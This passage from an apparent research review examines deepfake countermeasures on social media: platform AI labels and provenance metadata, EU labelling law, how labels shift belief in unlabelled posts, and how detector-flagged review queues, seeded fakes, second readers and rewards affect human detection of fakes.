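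The formula assumes that platforms label only deepfakes. Across the four platforms, an average of 9% of all the posts the audit collected with risk keywords carried an AI label, so most labels were probably on AI content that could not pass as a recording. With 910 unlabelled posts instead of 963, the share of deepfakes among them rises to 8%.

Labels are also a poor guide to how common deepfakes are. Viewers who counted only labelled deepfakes would estimate the prevalence at 3.7%, a third of the true figure. Those who counted every AI label would estimate 9%, which is closer only because labels on other AI content happen to make up for most of the unlabelled deepfakes.

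Whether labels help depends mostly on how viewers treat unlabelled posts. The table uses the earlier rough extrapolation, in which people looking for deepfakes catch about 45% of them at 11% prevalence. Labelling a third of the deepfakes makes the rest rarer among unlabelled posts, and by the same extrapolation people would then catch about 39% of those.

| Deepfakes recognised, out of 110 | No labels | A third labelled |
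|---|---|---|
| Viewer who checks every unlabelled post | 50 | 66 |
| Viewer who stops checking once labels exist | 50 | 37 |
| Viewer who never checks | 0 | 37 |

Trusting labels completely is a mistake only for viewers who could have caught more than a third of the fakes themselves. People can barely tell recent AI images from photographs, so few viewers could do that when fakes are rare, and even patchy labels would serve them better than their own judgment.

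Creators who want to pass off an invented riot as news have far more reason to hide the use of AI than creators who want to amuse people, so the unlabelled fakes are not a random selection. Rijsbosch and colleagues found much higher labelling rates among posts with keywords such as "madewithai" than among posts about public risks. When viewers are less wary of posts without labels, they are probably less wary of the fakes that do the most harm.

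### How many fakes platforms label

Platforms rely partly on creators to disclose AI use and partly on provenance signals, which are metadata or watermarks that record how a file was made. The most widely used metadata standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record to the file.

The audit's labelling rate of 33% is based on only 43 deepfakes, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 20% to 47%. Some labels are easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the full set appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open.

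Science Feedback found a lower labelling rate for AI-made misinformation, with only 16.5% visibly marked as synthetic across six platforms in October 2025. Platforms may label more of it now, but people who post falsehoods are unlikely to disclose that they used AI.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested automatic labelling under favourable conditions. In September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten popular AI tools, and uploaded the untouched files from new accounts. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable provenance signals. The other two had only a visible watermark, and excluding them raises the rate to 34 of 52 (65%).

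The online publication Indicator had run a similar test in March 2026 with content from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows Indicator's results, as Rijsbosch and colleagues report them, beside the results of their own test.

| Platform | March 2026 (Indicator) | September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
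| X | Not tested | 41% |

Labelling rates seem to have risen, though the September test used more tools and different files. The failures in March came largely from mismatched standards. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, Instagram seemed to read the kind of metadata that Meta's tools write but not C2PA, while LinkedIn read C2PA but not Meta's kind. Pinterest read OpenAI's version of C2PA but not Google's. Progress has also been uneven, as YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed an OpenAI video in September.

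These rates are close to the best that reading signals can currently achieve, because the researchers did nothing to remove the signals. Screenshots remove metadata, and so do the platforms. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still detect. So someone who saves a labelled clip from one platform and posts it on another may be posting an unmarked file.

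### Legal duties to label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks in everything the generators produce. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could cover a large share of the people who make and post AI content on social media. The Act also exempts certain standard edits from marking, and LeeYouk and Karahalios note that it adapts the disclosure rule for evidently artistic, fictional or satirical works.

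Neither duty applies to a platform merely because it hosts a deepfake. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms, lists "prominent markings" for deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms can take to reduce risks. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that this is an expectation, not a direct legal obligation.

The new law may therefore change less than its wording suggests. Fifteen of the 17 test files already carried a machine-readable mark before the grace period ended, so the weak point was whether platforms read and kept the marks. Marks will also do little to stop people who deliberately remove them.

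Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, describe China as the only country that requires labels nationwide on every type of AI content, wherever people post it publicly. They also surveyed 40 large platforms, using pages collected in mid-2025, and found that about a third had no explicit policy on AI content.

### Whether labels make people believe unlabelled posts

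In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in experiments that fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines made people believe the marked headlines less but unmarked ones slightly more, apparently because unmarked headlines seemed to have passed a check. They called this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

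Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated how sure they were that the event in each post had really happened.

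On a scale from 0 to 1, both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100). Most of that rise came from real photographs, which gained a statistically significant 0.024. Unlabelled AI images gained only 0.011, which could be due to chance. Seeing labels may have made people more trusting mainly of real photographs, but the study was too small to be sure.

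These figures allow a rough estimate of how complete labelling must be before it does more good than harm. Labels lower average belief in fakes if the loss of belief in the labelled ones outweighs the gain in the others:

r × (drop for labelled fakes) > (1 − r) × (rise for unlabelled fakes)

With a drop of 0.09 and a rise of 0.019, r must exceed about 17% to break even. In Pennycook's first experiment, as Pawelczyk and colleagues report it, warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in unmarked ones by 0.011, so r must exceed about 26%. The 16.5% that Science Feedback found would be too low by either estimate, though only just by the first, while the 33% in the 2026 audit would be high enough by both. Both estimates assume that the rise stays the same however many labels people see, which nobody has established.

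The size of the spillover varies across other experiments. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with a total of 11,044 people, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic ones. According to its analysis, labels suggested that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical of images in general, and the two effects cancelled out.

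We would expect that scepticism if people also treat labels as evidence of how common fakes are. An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues suggests that such beliefs matter. They presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either AI or a person, and the AI attribution lowered trust only among participants who thought they were looking at a mixture of both. But the warned viewers in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues showed that knowing fakes are present isn't enough to find them.

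Labels can also mislead people about posts that involve no AI. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and EU whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true, and true and false claims appeared equally often with real photographs and AI-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts.

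People in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. The label described only how a picture was made, but people apparently used it to judge whether the story was true. They also relied on it in the group where a third of the labels were wrong. This problem would remain even if platforms labelled every AI image, because a real photograph of an old flood can still have a caption about a new one.

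By contrast, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found no such spillover with headlines. This may be because people respond differently to pictures and text.

The evidence suggests that labels make people somewhat more trusting of unlabelled posts, but the effect is small and sometimes absent. None of these experiments reproduced a feed in which convincing fakes are rare. In the German study, half of the images involved AI, and the groups shown labels saw them on a quarter of all images. Someone who sees one label in a hundred posts may hardly think about labels, or may assume the other 99 posts are safe.

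Marking genuine content may help. When Pennycook's team also put "Verified" labels on some headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues, presumably because people no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had been checked. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose metadata confirms it. Suppose platforms marked 30% of the real posts in the earlier example as verified and still labelled a third of the deepfakes. About 10.5% of the unmarked posts would then be deepfakes, close to the original 11%, so viewers would have less reason to take a missing label as a sign that a post is real.

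### What labels do to the posts that carry them

A label that replaces detection should lower belief in false posts without affecting belief in true ones. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image and 82.1% of those with an unlabelled one. The gain was small, partly because most people rejected these claims anyway. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when images were labelled (d' of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels).

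In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels also lowered people's belief in true posts and their willingness to share them. Altay and Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many participants assumed that AI had done all the work on the labelled headlines.

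The penalty does not always appear. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that policy messages shifted people's views by about 10 percentage points on average. Whether a label attributed the messages to an AI or to a human expert made no significant difference, although 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels in *It Works When It Works* changed beliefs about who had made an image but not about whether it was truthful. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study in which labels made science misinformation seem more credible and correct information seem less credible.

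People can also know that a video is fake and still be swayed by it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 673 people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Some of them first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, but the videos continued to influence people despite the warning.

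Rijsbosch and colleagues place this study and a 2026 policy brief on AI transparency by Anja Bechmann and colleagues among several works that question how well labels work. The experiments still support labelling convincing deepfakes, because most found that labels reduced belief in fabricated images. They offer less support for putting the same label on every use of AI, because readers tend to count it against the story.

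### Warnings that exaggerate the flaw

Viewers have to take a text label on trust. Josephs and colleagues tested an alternative that makes the evidence easier to see. Their software predicts which parts of a face contain flaws that people would notice, then exaggerates the movement there, so that the face in a deepfake ripples and warps. They call the results "deepfake caricatures".

One study repeated the five conditions of the main experiment with new viewers and replaced every deepfake with a caricature. When only a fifth of the clips were fake, viewers caught about 95% of the caricatures, compared with 54.8% for ordinary deepfakes. They caught at least 92.6% when the clips were short, the video was blurred or they had a distracting task. Viewers were much better at telling fake clips from real ones, so the gain did not come from a greater readiness to say "fake".

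A second study compared caricatures with text. The 298 participants rated how sure they were that a clip was fake, saw a computer model's verdict and could then change their rating. One group read a sentence saying whether the model estimated the video to be real or fake. The other group saw the clip again, distorted if it was fake and unchanged if it was real. Half of the clips were fake.

Caricatures and written verdicts worked equally well for easy fakes. For medium and difficult ones, people who saw caricatures ended up more accurate and more confident than people who read a sentence. They also changed their ratings more often, though not by larger amounts. People who had been more confident at the start were less likely to change their ratings, whether or not they had been accurate.

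People often ignore written advice from a detector. Josephs and colleagues cite one experiment in which participants adjusted their answers only 24% of the time after seeing a model's verdict, and another in which people working with a 90% accurate model were right only 63% of the time.

The results show the best that such warnings could do, because in both studies every fake was distorted and no real clip was, as if the detector never made a mistake. In the second study, the researchers did this deliberately to measure the effect of the warning separately from the quality of the detector. The researchers had also left out fakes with no visible flaw, which would give the software nothing to exaggerate.

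Suppose instead that a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly distorts 5% of real clips, and that 10 of 1,000 clips are fake. If viewers call 95% of the distorted clips fake, they will flag about 7 fakes and 47 real clips, so about one in eight of the clips they flag will be fake. The other 3 fakes will not be distorted. If viewers catch 55% of these, as they did without help when 20% of clips were fake, they will catch about 83% of all the fakes. If they take an undistorted face as proof that a clip is real, they will catch about 67%.

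The second outcome is another form of the implied truth effect, and a more vivid warning might well strengthen it. Wrongly distorting a genuine clip also does more damage than wrongly labelling it. Someone who sees "AI-generated" on a genuine video of a police shooting can still watch it and disagree with the label, but distortion spoils the recording.

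## Human review of flagged content

A platform can have its own reviewers act on an automatic detector's results instead of showing those results to viewers. The detector scores every upload, and people judge only the uploads it flags. The reviewers know they are looking for fakes, and fakes are much more common in the clips they see than in the feed.

### What flagging does to prevalence

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 clips, 1% of them are deceptive fakes, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real clips. The review queue then holds 9,000 fakes and 49,500 real clips, so about 15% of it is fake.

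This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a real clip, so flagging raises the odds that a clip is fake from 1:99 to 2:11. For half the flagged clips to be fake, the detector would have to be 99 times as likely to flag a fake as a real clip.

A queue with 15% fakes resembles the low-prevalence condition of the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, where 20% of the clips were fake and viewers caught 55% of them. At that rate, reviewers would catch 4,950 fakes, about half of the original 10,000. At 73%, the rate when half the clips were fake, they would catch 6,570, about two-thirds. Based on the false alarm rates in the two conditions, they would also wrongly remove about 7,900 real clips in the first case and 13,900 in the second.

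Which rate is closer to the truth depends partly on feedback. Reviewers seldom find out for certain whether they were right, so rarity may affect them less than it did the viewers in the experiment. But the feedback they do get may be mostly about wrongful removals, because people whose fakes stay online have no reason to complain. That would probably make reviewers more reluctant to call a clip fake.

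Reviewers never see the 1,000 fakes that the detector missed. These make up about one in every 940 of the 941,500 unflagged clips. If the platform checked a random 5,000 of these clips, the sample would contain about five fakes on average, and with fakes that rare, reviewers would probably miss most of them.

The 90% and 5% in this example are generous. They correspond to an area under the ROC curve of about 98%, where guessing gives 50%. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* tested seven conventional detectors that had scored between 68% and 99% on public test sets. On realistic crisis videos, they averaged between 44% and 57%. The paper also simulated the effects of sharing clips on social media, which reduced the share of fakes that five versions of specially trained AI models recognised from 46% to 1.4%.

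A weaker detector that flagged 60% of fakes and 20% of real clips would produce a queue of 6,000 fakes and 198,000 real clips, so only 3% of the queue would be fake. By the earlier rough extrapolation from the Josephs experiment, reviewers would catch about 27% of the fakes in the queue, or about 1,600 of the original 10,000. They would also have to judge 3.5 times as many clips as with the stronger detector.

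Clips from newer generators are also harder for reviewers to recognise. In the crisis-video study, reviewers recognised 69% of clips from open-source generators, 53% from closed ones and 41% from Seedance 2.0.

### How people use a detector's verdict

Reviewers may see the detector's score as well as the clip. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of such scores in two online experiments with 15,016 people, reported in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*. People and a leading detection model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Altering the videos to disrupt how people process faces, for instance, made people less accurate but hardly affected the model. People who saw the model's estimate did better than people or the model alone, but wrong estimates often made them less accurate.

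*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports accuracy of 66% for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people who could revise their answers after seeing the model's estimate. That gain doesn't show that people used the advice well. The 65% comes from the public contest the model had won, while *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which re-analysed one of the experiments, reports that the model was right about 78% of the 54 videos used there. If the accuracy figures are comparable, people would have been more accurate copying the model every time than weighing its advice against their own impressions. As its full title indicates, the paper favours collecting human and machine judgments independently and then combining them.

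The detector's advice is a particular problem in a review queue because the detector has flagged every clip there. In the example, 85% of those flags are wrong. Reviewers who defer to the detector will remove many real clips, and reviewers who have learned to distrust it may dismiss fakes along with the false alarms.

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, each half fake. One set came from YouTube. For the other, volunteers used their own devices to film themselves at home doing things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet. People averaged 74% accuracy on the YouTube set and 78% on the home videos, while the detectors averaged 61% and 54%.

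People mostly erred by calling deepfakes real, and detectors by calling real videos fake. A review queue corrects only the second kind of error, because the platform removes a clip only if the detector flags it and a reviewer agrees. The reviewer can keep a real clip that the detector flagged, but a fake stays up if the reviewer judges it real. Averaging the two judgments instead would let a confident detector outweigh a hesitant reviewer.

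### Lessons from software that marks tumours

Experiments on mammograms show how people use machine advice when targets are rare. Computer-aided detection software draws a box around areas that might be cancer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) taught students with no medical training to find tumours in sets of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. Simulated software marked the right place in 60 of the images with tumours, marked the wrong place in 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

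The students missed the largest share of tumours in images with no mark. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance on the software. Some viewers similarly treat a missing AI label as a sign that a post is real, and a low detector score might have the same effect on a reviewer.

Kunar then had students search each image before seeing any marks. They missed 21% of the tumours, compared with 29% when marks appeared with the image, and false alarms did not change significantly. But the improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. Because students only had to say whether there was a tumour, trusting a wrong mark would still have counted as a hit. When the mark was right, students who saw it after searching missed more tumours (11%, compared with 6%). For tumours without a mark, the order made no significant difference.

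Making the marks optional also had mixed results. Students chose to see them for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

People do not necessarily perform better when they are told how reliable the detection software is. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested 645 people on 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a tumour. The software correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the tumours, and some groups were told the figure. Being told did not change how many tumours people missed, but it raised false alarms and lowered sensitivity (d').

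Kunar and colleagues suspect that the informed groups trusted the software too much. But false alarms rose only with the two less accurate versions, not with the 83% version, where trust should have been highest. The informed groups also had about as many false alarms as people who worked without software. They may have ignored software they knew to be poor, as Kunar and colleagues also suggest.

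The 83% figure could also mislead, because it measured only how often the software found a tumour. The software also marked 47 of the 188 healthy images, and only 10 of its 58 marks, or 17%, were on a tumour. A reviewer would make the equivalent mistake by hearing that a detector catches 90% of fakes and concluding that a flagged clip is 90% likely to be fake, when in the example the chance is 15%.

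According to Kunar and colleagues, changing how software presents its advice (*The message matters*) or how people are told about the software (*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*) can limit the harm while keeping the benefits.

These studies of videos and mammograms all used volunteers who worked for minutes or hours. None tested professional moderators, who judge clips for months and answer to a supervisor.

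### What remedies would do to the example queue

The table lists several changes a platform can make to the reviewers' work, with rough estimates of how each would affect the queue of 58,500 clips. The estimates assume that reviewers have a d' of 1.24, the average of the two conditions in the Josephs experiment, and that their threshold follows the earlier extrapolation, which gives a hit rate of 51% at 15% prevalence. The estimates also assume that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's and to each other's, which is too optimistic.

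| Arrangement | Clips judged | Fakes stopped, of 10,000 | Real clips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue, one reviewer per clip | 58,500 | 4,600 | 5,600 |
| Queue split by detector score | 58,500 | 5,700 | 4,000 |
| Known fakes added until 30% of the queue is fake | 70,700 | 5,700 | 9,000 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can remove a clip | 117,000 | 6,800 | 10,500 |
| Rewards that make a neutral threshold pay | 58,500 | 6,600 | 13,200 |

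### Sorting the queue

Splitting the queue is the only change in the table that both stops more fakes and removes fewer real clips. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real clips, a stricter cut-off would flag 70% of the fakes and 0.8% of the real clips. The clips above that cut-off would form a queue of about 15,000, of which 46% would be fake. The other 43,000 or so flagged clips would form a second queue, of which about 5% would be fake.

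Reviewers can then use a different threshold for each queue. In the queue with many fakes, they would catch about 72% of them, and in the other about 33%. The platform could also drop the second queue and review only the high-scoring clips. This would stop about 5,000 fakes, more than the single queue does, with a quarter of the work.

This is a calculation that assumes a very good detector, not an experimental result. If scores barely separate fakes from real clips, as in the crisis-video tests, both queues will contain about the same share of fakes and sorting won't help. Reviewers also have to know that the queues differ, either from the platform or from feedback. Some of the most convincing fakes will get low scores and end up in the queue where reviewers are least suspicious.

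Sorting could also use reviewers' judgments. In their study of remedies for the low-prevalence effect, Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether the target was there. The effect of rarity disappeared, but it returned when another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. A platform could ask reviewers which of ten clips looks most likely to be fake. Someone would still have to decide how many of the top-ranked clips to remove, but the platform could make that decision once, then check and adjust it, instead of relying on thousands of separate decisions by reviewers.

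### Adding known fakes

Airports already add known targets to their screeners' work. Threat image projection superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the scan of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that these tests make threats more common in the images screeners see and give them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Many airports also use screeners' hit rates on the tests to decide who must retrain.

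Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. That comparison may reflect other differences between the airports, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't examine them. The usual score is only a hit rate, so it can't show whether screeners have become more skilled or are just stopping more bags.

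Projected threats can also look unrealistic. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of them. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible error or an unlikely scenario. This was true of 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% of those that showed it in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such errors will score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

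A seeded fake, meaning a known fake placed in a reviewer's queue, avoids this problem because it is already a complete clip. But it may have other giveaways. Reviewers may remember a famous deepfake, and older fakes have flaws that newer generators no longer produce.

Becker and colleagues tested a version of this method on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. Mixing in 50 extra searches that all contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the overall share of searches with a T to 25%. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the extra searches worked about as well as presenting a block of 50 searches with feedback, half of which contained a T. That block was much like the practice bursts for airport officers.

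In further experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. Their hit rate in the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. Extra searches helped even without feedback, at least for the letter that appeared in most of them. This suggests that the extra searches work mainly by making targets seem more common. Students who received feedback did better overall.

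The extra searches helped students find only the kinds of targets those searches contained. When all the extra searches contained a T, students found more Ts but no more Os. The reason may be where students looked. Eye tracking showed that after extra searches that mostly contained one letter, they looked first at shapes that resembled it, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

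Fakes do not share a shape as Ts do, so reviewers who learn to look for the flaws in seeded face swaps may get no better at recognising an AI-generated flood scene. A platform would have to seed recent fakes of every kind it wanted reviewers to catch.

The lack of extra false alarms may not carry over either. Few people mistake an L for a T, but viewers in the Josephs experiment called between 16% and 28% of real clips fake. The table therefore assumes that seeded fakes only lower the reviewers' threshold for calling a clip fake. Raising the share of fakes in the queue from 15% to 30% would take about 12,200 known fakes and add a fifth to the reviewers' work. Reviewers would also remove about three more real clips for every extra fake they stopped.

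Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a seeded target, but feedback on every clip could raise reviewers' thresholds, as it did in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled. To measure false alarms as well as misses, a platform would also have to seed clips known to be real, which would reduce the share of fakes again.

### Second readers and pooled verdicts

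Two people can judge each clip without seeing each other's answer. Some breast-screening programmes use this method, and *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* compared it with reading by one radiologist on 99,013 mammograms. The second radiologist raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of healthy women recalled from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer.

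The trade-off was better in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covered 28,636 women. Double reading raised the hit rate from 87.8% to 94.8%, with about four extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Some cases went to consensus or arbitration, which may have prevented some unnecessary recalls.

Laboratory results are less consistent. Kunar describes an experiment in which two people who searched the same mammogram together became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, while two people who searched separately became more willing to report a tumour. Becker and colleagues note that the low-prevalence effect did not shrink in another experiment.

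Software can replace the second reader. In a randomised trial described in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index*, one radiologist with AI found 20% more cancers than two radiologists without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only this trial, conducted in one country with one AI system, has shown such an increase. It also recommends that each programme test the software on its own patients, because accuracy varies so much. Deepfake detectors vary even more, judging by their poor results on realistic crisis videos.

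Larger groups have done well at detecting synthetic media. In the study by Postiglione and colleagues, each video received about six human ratings. Combining them raised accuracy from 74% to 89% on the YouTube set and from 78% to 93% on the home videos. Adding the detectors' combined verdict raised accuracy to 94% on the YouTube set but did not improve it on the home videos. It also eliminated confident mistakes, in which a judge was nearly certain of the wrong answer. Individual people had made such mistakes on 17–19% of videos, and groups of people on 1–2%.

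*Warning*, the study of fake voice clips, found a similar gain from averaging listeners' answers, which raised the area under the ROC curve from about 75% for individual listeners to about 95%. Playing people examples of fakes beforehand made almost no difference once their answers were averaged.

These tests all used a far higher share of fakes than a review queue contains, so a platform would probably have to act on a video even when fewer than half the reviewers call it fake, as with the crowd verdicts in the Josephs experiment. Postiglione and colleagues also gave more weight to people who had been right more often about other videos. To do that, a platform would need to know some of the right answers, which seeded clips could also provide.

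Pooling judgments also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. *Can We Defend* identified 633 generated crisis videos that all five reviewers labelled real. On these videos, the seven conventional detectors averaged an area under the ROC curve of 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. So although people and machines make different mistakes on face swaps, that difference offers little protection against the most convincing generated footage.

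The other obstacle is the amount of work, since six judgments on every clip in the example queue would total 351,000. A platform might reserve this repeated review for clips that are spreading fast, where passing a fake or labeling a real clip fake would affect the most people.

### Paying for fakes found

The earlier formula for the best threshold gives a neutral threshold for a queue with 15% fakes if missing a fake is 5.5 times as bad as removing a real clip. In the table, this threshold stops 2,000 more fakes than the ordinary queue does but removes about 7,600 more real clips. That is nearly four real clips for each extra fake, the worst ratio in the table, because paying reviewers to be less strict gives them no more information about the clips.

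Reviewers may respond only partly to such rewards. In the reward study by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, prevalence still had more influence than points. This result comes from comparing separate experiments, each with 36 volunteers who searched for known objects. The researchers also describe a task without a time limit in which people preferred the most valuable items, however rare they were. Moderators usually have limited time for each clip, so the timed experiment is probably the better guide.

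A platform can also pay bonuses only for answers it can check, and it usually doesn't know whether an ordinary upload is fake. Bonuses would therefore have to depend on seeded clips, and reviewers who learned to recognise those clips could earn them without catching any more of the fakes that people upload.
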